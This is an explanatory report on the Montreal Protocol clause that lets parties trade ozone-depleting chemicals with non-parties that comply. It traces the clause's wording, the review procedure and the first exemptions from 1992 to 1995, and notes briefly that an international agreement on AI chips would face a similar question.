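# The Montreal Protocol clause that lets complying non-parties trade as if they were parties

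## The ban on trade with states outside the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty under which states limit their production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, sets general duties to protect the ozone layer but does not limit any particular chemical. Every state eventually joined the Protocol. *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization guide to export controls, dates universal ratification to 2009.

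For the twenty years before that, some states had not joined the Protocol. Article 4 requires parties, the states that have agreed to be bound, to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties. Paragraph 8 of the article lets the parties lift the ban for a non-party that follows the rules anyway. Drafters of an agreement among states to limit AI chips or large training runs would also have to decide how to treat trade with non-parties, including those that comply.

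### The chemicals and the limits

This report refers often to four families of chemicals. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and manufacturers used them as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, solvents and foaming agents. Halons contain bromine and went mostly into fire extinguishers. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen as well as chlorine and do far less damage to the ozone layer per tonne, so industry adopted them as a temporary replacement for CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain neither chlorine nor bromine and do not deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. According to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note from the UN Environment Programme, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, mostly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. The parties added HFCs to the Protocol that year.

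Each party has one limit on its production of each group of chemicals and another on its consumption, usually set as a percentage of what it produced or consumed in a base year. The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which includes changes the parties made up to 2018, required each industrial country to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut it to a quarter of that level from 1994 and end it from 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. Article 5 let developing countries with low consumption per head delay their CFC and halon cuts by ten years.

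"Consumption" has a technical meaning:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The formula for consumption measures the new supply a country keeps for itself in a year, not how much CFC leaks from refrigerators, so a tonne stored in a warehouse counts as consumed. Production excludes recycled material, quantities destroyed by an approved process, and quantities used entirely as raw material for other chemicals.

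A tonne of one chemical can do much more harm to ozone than a tonne of another. UNEP's *Article 3* therefore requires each party to multiply the quantity of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures its effect on ozone relative to CFC-11, before adding up the group. The table shows this calculation for the CFCs of an invented country, using the potentials listed in UNEP's *Annex A*.

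| | Tonnes | Ozone-depleting potential | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 produced | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| CFC-113 produced | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| CFC-115 imported | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| CFC-12 exported | 400 | 1.0 | −400 |
| **Consumption** | | | **1,060** |

If the country's ceiling is 1,100 weighted tonnes, it complies. The weights differ widely between families. A hundred tonnes of halon-1301, which has an ozone-depleting potential of 10, count as 1,000 weighted tonnes. A hundred tonnes of the common refrigerant HCFC-22, listed at 0.055 in UNEP's *Annex C*, count as 5.5. HFCs have no effect on ozone, so the parties weight them by global warming potential instead.

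### What Article 4 forbids

The import ban came first. Since 1 January 1990, under the current wording in UNEP's *Article 4*, each party has had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from any state outside the Protocol. Later paragraphs repeat the ban, with a separate starting date, for each group of chemicals that the parties added.

The export ban followed three years later, and the parties amended it before it took effect. The 1987 wording, which survives in an older version of UNEP's *Article 4*, required only developing countries operating under Article 5 to stop exporting to non-parties, from 1 January 1993. An industrial country could go on selling to them, but since that date Article 3 has not let exporters subtract such sales when calculating their consumption, so the sales count toward the exporter's own limit. If 150 of the 400 tonnes exported in the example went to a state outside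 the Protocol, the country's consumption would be 1,210 weighted tonnes, above its ceiling of 1,100. The amended text requires all parties to ban exports to non-parties.

A ban on the chemicals alone would have left an obvious way round. The Protocol's definition of a controlled substance excludes anything already inside a manufactured product, so a factory in an outside state could have filled refrigerators with CFC-12 and shipped the refrigerators. Paragraph 3 therefore told the parties to draw up a list of products containing CFCs or halons and to ban imports of those from non-parties as well. They adopted the list in Nairobi on 21 June 1991. As UNEP's *Annex V* and UNEP's *Annex D* (1991) show between them, it covers:

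- air conditioning units for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, freezers, dehumidifiers, water coolers, ice machines, air conditioners and heat pumps
- aerosols other than medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers (ingredients for making plastic foam)

Household goods that people take with them when they move are exempt. The list took effect on 27 May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it then had a year to impose the ban. Singapore had objected, but by the end of 1992 it intended to withdraw most of its objection, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/16*.

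Under paragraph 4, the parties were to determine by 1 January 1994 whether they could also restrict products made with CFCs or halons but not containing them. A common example is a circuit board cleaned with CFC-113, since the solvent evaporates and leaves nothing for a customs officer to find. In 1993, after the Protocol's technology and economics panel had studied the question, the parties concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was not feasible "at this stage", and asked the panel to review the question at regular intervals. An outside state could therefore still use the chemicals in its factories and sell the products to parties, as long as no CFC or halon remained in them.

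Paragraph 5 requires parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. Paragraph 6 bars them from giving new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting plants and equipment that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recovering, recycling or destroying the chemicals and technology for developing substitutes.

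### Why ban the trade at all

Article 4 does not give its reasons, but two purposes account for nearly all of it.

One purpose of the ban is to keep production from moving outside the treaty. If the parties cut their CFC output while demand holds up, the price rises, and a producer can profit by building a plant in a state with no limits and selling back to the parties. Moving production this way does nothing for the ozone layer. The import ban stops the producer from selling CFCs to the parties, and the product list stops it from selling them inside refrigerators and air conditioners. Paragraphs 5 and 6 make the new plant harder to build and finance.

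The other purpose is to discourage states from staying outside the Protocol. An outside state benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it contributes to the cuts, so it is tempted to leave them to others. Rules of this kind are generally called *non-party trade provisions*. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, says that they give states an incentive to ratify and prevent free riding. Under the Montreal Protocol, non-parties without their own CFC plants lost their suppliers, and those with plants lost their foreign customers. The pressure grew as more states joined, because the remaining outsiders had fewer trading partners. It was always weakest against large countries that could make what they needed and sell it at home. Duncan Brack concluded in a 1996 study that the trade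 provisions contributed significantly to the Protocol's success in attracting signatories.

### A party for one chemical and an outsider for another

The parties can change the Protocol by *adjustment* or by *amendment*. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. The parties try to agree on it by consensus, but if they cannot, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing-country parties and a majority of the others. It then binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is in effect a further treaty and binds only the states that ratify it.

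A state could belong to the 1987 Protocol and accept every cut in CFCs, yet have no obligation on carbon tetrachloride, which the first amendment added in 1990. Under paragraph 9 of Article 4, which was not in the 1987 text, the term "State not party to this Protocol" includes, for a given substance, any state that has not accepted the limits on that substance, even if it belongs to the Protocol. The trade ban therefore treats such a state as a non-party when it buys carbon tetrachloride, although it is still a party when it buys CFC-12.

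In UNEP's *Decision IV/17A* of 1992, the parties clarified that the export ban on CFCs and halons applied only to states outside the original Protocol. Late ratifiers, the parties that had not yet ratified the 1990 amendment, could therefore continue to buy both. The export ban on the chemicals added in 1990 would not start until 10 August 1993, which gave late ratifiers some months to ratify the amendment.

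UNEP's *Amendments* lists five amendments, each named after the city where the parties agreed it. Several of their trade bans start on dates that depend on when the amendment took effect. ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an entry in a database of environmental law, gives that date as 14 June 1994 for the Copenhagen Amendment, and a companion entry gives 25 February 2002 for the Beijing Amendment. Where parties had a year after the amendment took effect to impose an import ban, the table shows the last day of that one-year period.

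| Agreed | What it added | Trade ban with non-parties began |
|---|---|---|
| Original Protocol, 1987 | CFCs and halons | Imports 1 January 1990, exports 1 January 1993 |
| London, 1990 | Further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 10 August 1993 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs (consumption only), methyl bromide, hydrobromofluorocarbons | 14 June 1995 for hydrobromofluorocarbons; none yet for the others |
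| Montreal, 1997 | No new chemical; a trade ban for methyl bromide and a duty to license imports and exports | November 2000 for methyl bromide |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane; production limits and a trade ban for HCFCs | 25 February 2003 for bromochloromethane, 1 January 2004 for HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs | 1 January 2033 |

The ban on trade in a substance often took effect long after the limits on it. HCFCs came under the Protocol in 1992, but parties could trade them with any state until 2004. Two amendments set the limits on HCFCs, so it was unclear which one a state had to ratify to count as a party for those substances. Argentina raised the point in 2003, in comments that UNEP circulated, and the parties had to settle it.

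The ban on trade in HFCs starts later still, on 1 January 2033, provided at least seventy parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to the text reprinted in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Ratifications passed seventy long ago, and the treaty record in the United Nations' *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal* confirms the date. By July 2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the draft note from UNEP. The other 25 will become non-parties for HFCs in 2033 unless they ratify first, so Article 4 still matters even though every state has joined the Protocol.

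### The outsider that obeys the rules

Both purposes of the ban depend on non-parties continuing to make and use the chemicals without limits, and some states do not. A state might close its CFC plants on the Protocol's schedule and publish its figures but not ratify, perhaps because its parliament is slow. No producer would gain by moving there, so cutting off trade with it would do nothing for the ozone layer. But if the parties trade with it freely, it has one less reason to join, and it can later abandon the limits without breaking any promise.

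National governments had to tell their customs officers which imports the ban covered. In its *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000*, the New Zealand government exempted imports that came from "a party or a complying country", so it treated complying non-parties the same as parties. Paragraph 8 leaves the decision about each such non-party to the parties collectively. They had to decide what a non-party should gain by complying and how to verify its compliance.

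## What the clause requires and how a request is decided

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 is a single sentence containing several conditions. UNEP's *Parties that have filed a request to make use of Article 4* (2003), a note by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Protocol, gives the wording of each version from 1987 to the Beijing Amendment of 1999. The Beijing version is still in force, and the table breaks it into its parts.

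| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Article" | The paragraph overrides trade bans elsewhere in Article 4 |
| "imports and exports referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4 ter" | The exemption can cover both the chemicals and products made with them |
| "may be permitted from, or to, any State not party to this Protocol" | Parties may trade with the outside state but need not |
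| "if that State is determined, by a meeting of the Parties" | Only the parties together can make the finding, or *determination* |
| "in full compliance with Article 2, Articles 2A to 2I and this Article" | The state must keep to the control measures (the limits and phase-out dates) and to Article 4 itself |
| "submitted data to that effect as specified in Article 7" | The state must report the same figures as a party |

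### The conditions

The applicant must be a "State not party to this Protocol", which under paragraph 9 covers both states that never joined and states that are late to ratify. The word "State" left open whether Taiwan qualified.

Only a Meeting of the Parties, the annual conference that takes the Protocol's formal decisions, can make the finding. A government that is satisfied with a non-party's record cannot resume trade on that basis alone. A state that starts to comply just after one Meeting has to wait about a year for the next.

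A non-party has no obligations under the Protocol, so the parties have to judge its "full compliance" by asking whether it would be in compliance if the limits bound it. The test covers all the control measures, so a state that wants only to import HCFCs must also meet the limits on halons and methyl bromide. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, described a narrower test, under which the state had to show compliance only for the chemical it wanted to trade. The Secretariat checked other chemicals too in 2003, when twenty late ratifiers asked for exemptions so they could keep trading HCFCs. In its table of their records, UNEP flagged possible breaches by seven of them, including excess halon consumption in Cameroon and Mexico.

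That table lists Papua New Guinea and Russia as having used more methyl bromide than the limit allowed, but the Secretariat added that the limit did not apply to them yet, because neither had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. The test is awkward in such cases because paragraph 8, read literally, requires a state to meet limits it has not accepted.

The words "this Article" separately require the state to refuse to trade the chemicals with other outside states, unless the parties have found those states compliant too. Suppose an outside state with a ceiling of 350 weighted tonnes imports 300 tonnes of CFC-12 from a party, uses 100 and sells 200 to a neighbour that has no limits. Even if it subtracts nothing for the sale, its consumption is 300 weighted tonnes, so it has met the control measures. But 200 tonnes of CFC-12 have reached a country that the parties had agreed not to supply. The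 condition on Article 4 rules out the sale. It also strengthens the ban, because each outside state that qualifies must refuse to trade with those that do not.

Article 7 requires figures on the production, imports and exports of each controlled substance for a baseline period and every year afterwards. Parties report trade with non-parties separately from trade with one another. The figures on trade with non-parties are the main evidence in the data on whether a state obeys Article 4, but they do not cover its other duties under that article, such as withholding subsidies for chemical plants in non-parties.

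### What the exemption allows

Once a state has met the conditions, parties may trade with it, but paragraph 8 does not oblige them to. Vanuatu's *Ozone Layer Protection Act 2010* defines a "non-complying country" as any country that is not a party to the Protocol, with no exception for a country that the parties have found compliant. Every state had joined the original Protocol by then, so the omission could have affected only states that were late to ratify its amendments.

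The exemption lifts the bans on trade in the chemicals and products, but the restrictions on technology and subsidies in paragraphs 5 and 6 still apply, so the non-party is not treated exactly like a party.

The wording also does not change the Article 3 rule for counting sales to non-parties. On a literal reading, CFC-12 sold to a complying state outside the Protocol would still count toward the seller's ceiling, as it would if the buyer had no limits. An exporter close to its ceiling would therefore have a reason to prefer customers in states that had joined.

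### How the wording changed

In 1987 paragraph 8 covered only imports. It let a party buy from a complying non-party, but it did not help a non-party that made no CFCs and needed to buy them. This mattered little while industrial countries could still sell to non-parties. When the London Amendment banned these sales, it also extended paragraph 8 to exports.

| Version | Trade that parties may exempt | Control measures the state must meet |
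|---|---|---|
| Original Protocol, 1987 | Imports | Article 2 |
| London, 1990 | Imports and exports | Articles 2 and 2A to 2E |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Imports and exports | Articles 2, 2A to 2E and 2G |
| Montreal, 1997 | Imports and exports | Articles 2, 2A to 2E, 2G and 2H |
| Beijing, 1999 | Imports and exports | Articles 2 and 2A to 2I |
| Kigali, 2016 | Imports and exports | Articles 2 and 2A to 2J |

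The Copenhagen Amendment limited HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide in Articles 2F, 2G and 2H respectively, but it added only Article 2G to paragraph 8. This was probably because hydrobromofluorocarbons were the only one of the three under a trade ban at the time. The later amendments that extended the trade ban to the other two also added the matching articles to paragraph 8, and the Beijing Amendment added the new Article 2I on bromochloromethane. Under the Copenhagen and Montreal wordings, a non-party could therefore exceed the HCFC limits and still qualify for an exemption.

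The Kigali Amendment extends the list to Article 2J, which limits HFCs. Like the HFC trade ban, this change takes effect on 1 January 2033. Under the schedules reprinted by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, industrial countries will then have to limit HFC consumption to 30 per cent of their baseline, and developing countries to 90 per cent of theirs. A state that has not ratified the Kigali Amendment by 2033 could keep trading HFCs under paragraph 8 only if it had made the same cuts as the parties.

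### From the request to the decision

Paragraph 8 does not lay down a procedure. In 2012 the parties wrote a standing one into paragraph 6 of UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2*, for states that had not ratified the Beijing Amendment:

1. The state sends a request to the Ozone Secretariat before the start of the last Implementation Committee meeting ahead of the Meeting of the Parties.
2. The Secretariat notifies the Committee.
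3. The Committee reviews the state's Article 7 data and drafts a recommendation.
4. The parties consider the request at their Meeting. They consider such requests annually, so a state that wants a longer exemption has to apply again.

As written, this procedure does not cover states that have ratified the Beijing Amendment but not the Kigali Amendment. The parties would have to adapt it before using it for requests about HFCs.

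The Implementation Committee handles compliance problems before they reach the full Meeting. Under the 1992 version of UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure*, the Meeting elects ten parties to the Committee for two years, chosen for geographical balance, and the Committee normally meets twice a year. Its members represent their governments. Victor contrasted this with the International Labour Organization, where most members of the supervisory committees serve as individual experts. A party with a stake in a matter may not help draft the recommendation on it.

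The Committee can ask a state for more information through the Secretariat. It can gather information inside a party's territory only if that party invites it. The rules do not mention visits to non-parties.

A state outside the Protocol also had little chance to argue its case in person. The 1992 rules let a party take part when the Committee discusses a formal submission about that party's compliance, but they give non-parties no right to attend. Victor, whose study covers the Committee's work through 1995, mentions one occasion when non-parties attended by invitation. Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan discussed their situation with the Committee because its handling of Russia's non-compliance was likely to affect them. An environmental group that asked to attend in June 1995 was refused on the ground that confidential or delicate information might come up.

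The Committee can only make recommendations. In 2025, for example, Guinea asked to revise the consumption data that set its HFC baseline. According to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, the Committee noted Guinea's efforts to supply the information that an earlier decision required for such revisions and forwarded the matter to the Meeting of the Parties.

The parties can have little time to study a recommendation. The 1992 rules entitled them to the Committee's report six weeks before their Meeting. In 2026 the Committee is due to meet in Kigali on 30 and 31 October, and the Meeting of the Parties opens there on 2 November, according to UNEP's *Presentation by the Ozone Secretariat on data and information* (2026). If a state used the 2012 procedure that year, it could file on 29 October and have an answer by 6 November.

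In Decision XXIV/2, the parties granted the exemption to seven developing countries after finding, from their Article 7 data, that they were in full compliance. The exemption applied from 1 January 2013. The parties set both the finding and the exemption to expire at the end of the next annual Meeting, so the exemption lasted less than a year. Paragraph 8 contains no time limit. By adding one, the parties avoided having to prove a breach to end an exemption, because they could decline to grant another to a state that stopped complying.

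The same decision gave other developing countries a quicker route. A country that had not yet ratified the Beijing Amendment could write to the Secretariat by 31 March 2013, stating that it intended to ratify as soon as possible, certifying that it complied with the control measures and with Article 4, and supplying supporting data. It then fell outside the definition of a non-party until the end of the next Meeting, and the Secretariat posted its papers online within a week. Trade could continue without the Committee or the Meeting first examining the claim. The parties had used a similar arrangement for industrial countries in decision XV/3 of 2003. This is not an exemption under paragraph 8, because a state that no longer counts as a non-party does not need one, but it had the same effect on trade.

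### How thorough the check was

Victor reports that by the end of 1995, the Committee had considered data from 22 states that wanted an exemption and had accepted the data from 13 of them as sufficient. Nearly all its work on data concerned missing figures, and it gave little attention to whether the figures it had were right. The Secretariat or any party could formally question the accuracy of a state's data, but none did in those years. The Committee also had the authority to check data itself but never used it. The Secretariat did check whether incoming figures were reasonable, and it wrote to the government if they were not.

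The Committee also tended to defer to governments. Lebanon submitted a population figure very different from the United Nations estimate, and the Committee advised that Lebanon's figure must stand. A country's population figure could affect whether it qualified for the later deadlines for developing countries. Parties could also report estimates where they lacked data, and Victor noted that a government could presumably manipulate these estimates.

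This was a particular weakness for decisions under paragraph 8. A state that wants an exemption has a strong reason to submit its figures, because it cannot get one without them, but it has an equally strong reason to submit figures that pass. A review for missing data does nothing to counter the second incentive.

Victor did not think poor data had yet caused much trouble in the ozone agreements. He attributed this to the characteristics of the chemicals and the commitments, and he expected data quality to matter far more for the climate treaty. But he described cases in which the US Customs Service had found importers using false documents to pass off newly made chemicals as recycled. A government that had not caught such shipments would have reported the wrong totals in good faith, and the Committee's review would not have revealed the error.

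The data were also out of date. In October 2003 the Secretariat judged the applicants on their 2002 consumption, for trade that would begin in January 2004. A state could have exceeded its limits throughout 2003 and still appeared compliant when the parties met.

Compliance with Article 4 received the least scrutiny. The Secretariat's 2003 table has columns for data reporting and the control measures, but none for whether the applicant refused to trade with non-parties that were not complying. A few weeks later, in decision XV/3, the parties left late ratifiers to certify this themselves.

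By 2012 the parties were willing to skip a separate review of each state. In the preamble to Decision XXIV/2, they acknowledged that the Committee had "not specifically considered" six of the seven states under paragraph 8. They relied instead on the Committee's general report to that year's Meeting, which showed all six in compliance. This was a reasonable shortcut for late ratifiers, which already reported to the Secretariat as parties to the Protocol. The parties would have had no such record for a state that had never joined, unless it had chosen to report.

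### How national law put the findings into effect

Exporters and customs officers do not read the decisions of the Meeting of the Parties, so governments had to write the findings into their own rules. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Regulations 1996* define a "complying country" as one determined, "in accordance with the Montreal Protocol", to be in full compliance with the control measures and Article 4. This definition follows paragraph 8 closely and leaves the parties to judge compliance. If there is any doubt, a certificate from the Minister of Foreign Affairs is conclusive evidence of whether a country qualifies, so customs officers do not have to interpret the treaty.

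A government that copies the treaty's wording has to keep the copy up to date. The New Zealand government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) added Article 2J, which limits HFCs, to the definition almost fourteen years before the same change takes effect in paragraph 8. If the parties found today that a state complies with Articles 2A to 2I, that finding would not literally meet New Zealand's definition, though the minister's certificate could settle the matter. The Cook Islands government's *Ozone Layer Protection Regulations 2008* (2008) contain a definition much like New Zealand's, but its list of articles lags behind the treaty's and still resembles the Copenhagen version of 1992.

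In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first decided for itself which states complied. A January 2003 rule allowed trade in HCFCs with foreign states listed as complying with the relevant amendment. As EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2004) explains, the agency read this as covering any state that it had determined to be in compliance, whereas paragraph 8 reserves that determination for the Meeting of the Parties.

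EPA changed the rule in June 2004 to match decision XV/3. It explained that under the Clean Air Act the stricter provision governs when the ozone title of the act conflicts with the Protocol, so the agency could not authorise trade that Article 4 and the decision ruled out. It added that it did not want restrictions stricter than the Protocol required either. The new rule allowed HCFC trade with three groups:

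- parties that had ratified the Beijing Amendment
- parties that had sent the Secretariat the notice, certificate and data described in decision XV/3
- developing-country parties operating under Article 5

All of these had joined the original Protocol. Under the rule, a state that had not joined it at all could not qualify, even with a finding under paragraph 8. The words "may be permitted" allow a party to be this strict, although EPA had said it did not want to be.

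The two governments also differed on which states needed an exemption. New Zealand's regulations treat a state as a party for HCFCs once it has ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. From 2004, the American rule required industrial countries to ratify the Beijing Amendment as well. An industrial country that had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment could therefore receive HCFCs from New Zealand without an exemption, but from the United States only after sending its papers to the Secretariat. EPA said decision XV/3 was necessary because governments were adopting conflicting interpretations of this kind.

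American companies had to find out for themselves which countries they could trade with. EPA printed a list in the 2004 rule, warned that it might need additions, and recommended the Secretariat's online list as the most complete. *Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2005), a guidance document for companies, told them to check both lists before trading HCFCs with an industrial country that had not ratified the Copenhagen and Beijing Amendments. They could trade with developing countries even if those countries had not ratified, because developing countries did not yet face any HCFC limits. EPA revised the rule again in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), after those limits took effect.

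The American regulations also had an annex for nations that complied with the Protocol without being parties to it. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2012), the annex contains only the word "Reserved", which marks an empty place in the code. A more recent table of contents from J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, shows the whole appendix as reserved.

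## The first exemptions, 1992 to 1995

The parties granted the first exemptions at their Fourth Meeting, in Copenhagen from 23 to 25 November 1992. The London Amendment had entered into force on 10 August, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). From 1 January 1993 parties could no longer sell CFCs and halons to states outside the Protocol, so non-parties that imported these chemicals had about five weeks left to secure their supply.

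### Colombia

The parties made a separate decision, UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*, for Colombia, which had not joined the Protocol. They applied the exceptions in paragraph 8 to Colombia from the day the export ban began until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for it. Their stated grounds, which closely follow the clause, were that Colombia was in full compliance with the control measures and Article 4 and had sent its Article 7 data first to the Secretariat and then to the meeting.

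The parties set no expiry date for Colombia's exemption and did not ask for data from later years. Under the decision's wording, Colombia could have kept the exemption until it ratified, even if its consumption had risen above the limits. All the exemptions the parties granted over the next two years had an end date.

The Secretariat does not seem to have followed up on the case. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director to the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (1993) lists the action taken on each Copenhagen decision, and the entry for Colombia is only "Noted". Colombia was still a non-party when it attended the next meeting, in Bangkok in November 1993. It joined the Protocol and the London Amendment that December. Both took effect for Colombia in March 1994, so the exemption lasted about fourteen months.

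### The provisional route

UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* let any other non-party qualify for the exemption if, by 31 March 1993, it had notified the Secretariat that it was in full compliance and had sent supporting data. The parties determined that any such state was in compliance before they knew which states would apply. They called this determination provisional and left the final decision to the Fifth Meeting, which would consider any comments from the Implementation Committee.

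The provisional exemption was narrower than Colombia's because it lifted only the export bans. A party could sell CFCs to a state that had filed but could not buy them from it. This helped non-parties that depended on imports, but not those that wanted to export their own CFCs.

Non-parties had only nine weeks to compile their figures. UNEP reports that the Secretariat wrote to them about the 31 March deadline on 27 January 1993, when the ban on CFC exports had already been in force for almost four weeks. On 1 April, the Secretariat sent every country producing the chemicals a list of the states that had filed. The parties received the data on 5 May, and the Committee considered them on 26 August. Exporters could therefore have supplied the listed states for almost five months before the Committee considered any of the data.

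Of the twenty-three governments that filed, twelve were outside the Protocol and needed the exemption to buy CFCs and halons. The other eleven had joined the Protocol but not yet ratified the London Amendment, so they needed the exemption only for the chemicals the amendment had added. The export ban on those chemicals began on 10 August 1993 and the exemption ran out at the November meeting, so it protected these eleven governments for little more than three months.

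UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993) gives the Committee's verdicts:

| | Data satisfied the decision | More information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Protocol | Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar, Viet Nam | Comoros, Congo, Dominican Republic, Gabon, Laos, Madagascar, Mali, Suriname |
| Outside the London Amendment only | Belgium, Hong Kong, Jordan, Nicaragua, Poland, Sudan, Turkey, Uruguay, Yugoslavia | Malta |

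The Philippines had also filed but appears in neither column. It may have ratified in the meantime, as some of the other applicants had. The table accounts for all 22 states and 13 acceptances that Victor counted up to the end of 1995, which suggests that no new applicant came forward in the two years after this meeting.

The Committee's report lists the thirteen states whose data it accepted as meeting the requirements of the Copenhagen decision, but gives no figures or reasons for any of them. Seven of the ten members attended the meeting, which lasted one day and also covered the parties' own data and new reporting forms. The Committee asked the Secretariat to obtain the missing information from the other nine states before the parties met in Bangkok.

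At the same meeting the Committee found that only 55 of the 100 parties due to report had reported in full. Twelve states that had ratified before the end of 1991, including Italy, Iran and Ukraine, had sent no data at all. They could still trade with other parties because they were parties themselves, whereas Viet Nam and Myanmar had to send figures before anyone could sell them CFCs. The applicants had chosen to file, so one would expect them to report better than the parties as a group, but the prospect of trade evidently led them to send data, which Italy had not done despite its treaty obligation.

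Non-parties did not get the flexibility that parties had under the limits. Industrial countries had to end halon consumption from 1994, except for uses that governments nominated and the parties agreed were essential. One non-party submitted a nomination, but UNEP says it was not considered. This made no difference in practice, because the parties approved no halon production for essential uses in 1994. But in another year, a non-party might have had to meet a stricter limit than a party with the same needs.

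### Four extensions

The Fifth Meeting took place in Bangkok from 17 to 19 November 1993. In UNEP's *Decision V/3*, the parties noted the data without ruling on each applicant individually. They asked the Secretariat to tell the non-parties that the trade restrictions applied to all of them as Article 4 provided, and then extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey.

The parties had in effect used the clause to cover delays in ratification. Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey had all asked for more time while they finished ratifying the London Amendment, although paragraph 8 does not require a state to be on its way to ratifying. According to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), one representative said from the floor that his country complied with the Protocol but had not completed ratification. The quality of the data does not explain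 which countries received extensions. The Committee had accepted the figures from Viet Nam and Myanmar, and both countries attended the Bangkok meeting as non-parties, but neither received an extension. Malta did, although the Committee had found its data incomplete in August.

The extension came with conditions:

- It ran only until the Sixth Meeting, in 1994.
- By 31 March 1994 each country had to send its data for 1993, which the Committee would review.
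- The data had to show that the country had fully complied with the control measures and Article 4 throughout 1993.

The parties added that they would grant future exemptions of this kind only in accordance with paragraph 8. They seem to have regarded the extension as looser than a proper determination. For 1992 they noted only that the four countries had reported full compliance and supplied supporting data, and made no finding of their own.

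In Bangkok, the parties also elected Jordan to the Implementation Committee, which was about to review Jordan's data, although Jordan could not help draft a recommendation about itself. They reclassified Malta as a developing country operating under Article 5, with effect from 1991. The Secretariat had treated Malta as an industrial country on the basis of Malta's own figures, but Malta then sent new figures that put its consumption below the Article 5 threshold of 0.3 kilograms a head. The later Article 5 deadlines made the test of "full compliance" much easier for Malta to pass. Jordan and Turkey were also on the developing-country timetable, so Poland was the only one of the four that had to keep pace with the industrial countries.

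By the Sixth Meeting, only Poland and Turkey still needed the exemption. The Committee drafted a text on the two countries in Nairobi on 3 October 1994, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1994), and the parties adopted it that month as UNEP's *Decision VI/4*. They noted that both countries had submitted data demonstrating full compliance in 1993, and asked them to file again by 31 March 1995 to remain eligible for treatment as parties in 1995–96. They also welcomed both countries' intention to ratify in 1995, a point they added to the Committee's draft, which is reprinted in UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002).

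Turkey kept to that timetable, and Poland missed it by most of a year:

| State | Had still to join in January 1993 | Exempted by decisions | Ratified the London Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | London Amendment | IV/17C, V/3 | November 1993 |
| Colombia | Protocol and London Amendment | IV/17B | December 1993 |
| Malta | London Amendment | IV/17C, V/3 | February 1994 |
| Turkey | London Amendment | IV/17C, V/3, VI/4 | April 1995 |
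| Poland | London Amendment | IV/17C, V/3, VI/4 | October 1996 |

After Bangkok, a non-party could still apply individually under paragraph 8. In August 1995 the Committee considered the former communist states that had not yet joined the Protocol. According to UNEP, the Committee warned that any party trading with them in the controlled chemicals was in breach. It urged these states to ratify as soon as possible or, "at a minimum", to submit data under paragraph 8 so that they might be able to import the chemicals.

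### Poland's compliance after 1993

The Committee's agenda for 25 August 1995 included the follow-up to decision VI/4 (UNEP, 1995). The Committee met again on 31 August and considered the possibility that Poland would break the limits.

Poland had joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Russia and Ukraine in a statement that they might be unable to meet their obligations. All five were moving from central planning to market economies. According to UNEP's *Decision VII/17*, which deals with Belarus, the Committee treated the statement as a formal submission under the rule that lets a party report its own difficulties. Victor found that no party had used the submissions procedure before.

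The statement does not prove that the parties were wrong about Poland in 1994. They had made a finding about 1993, and the statement concerned possible breaches. In Belarus's case the parties recorded that the country was in compliance in 1995 and might fall out of it in 1996. Poland could have met every limit in 1993 and still have had good reason to worry about later years, because the limits for industrial countries were tightening very fast. The Ozone Secretariat gives these figures for the main CFCs and for halons, as a share of each country's 1986 consumption:

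| Year | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 and 1995 | 25% | 0 |
| From 1996 | 0 | 0 |

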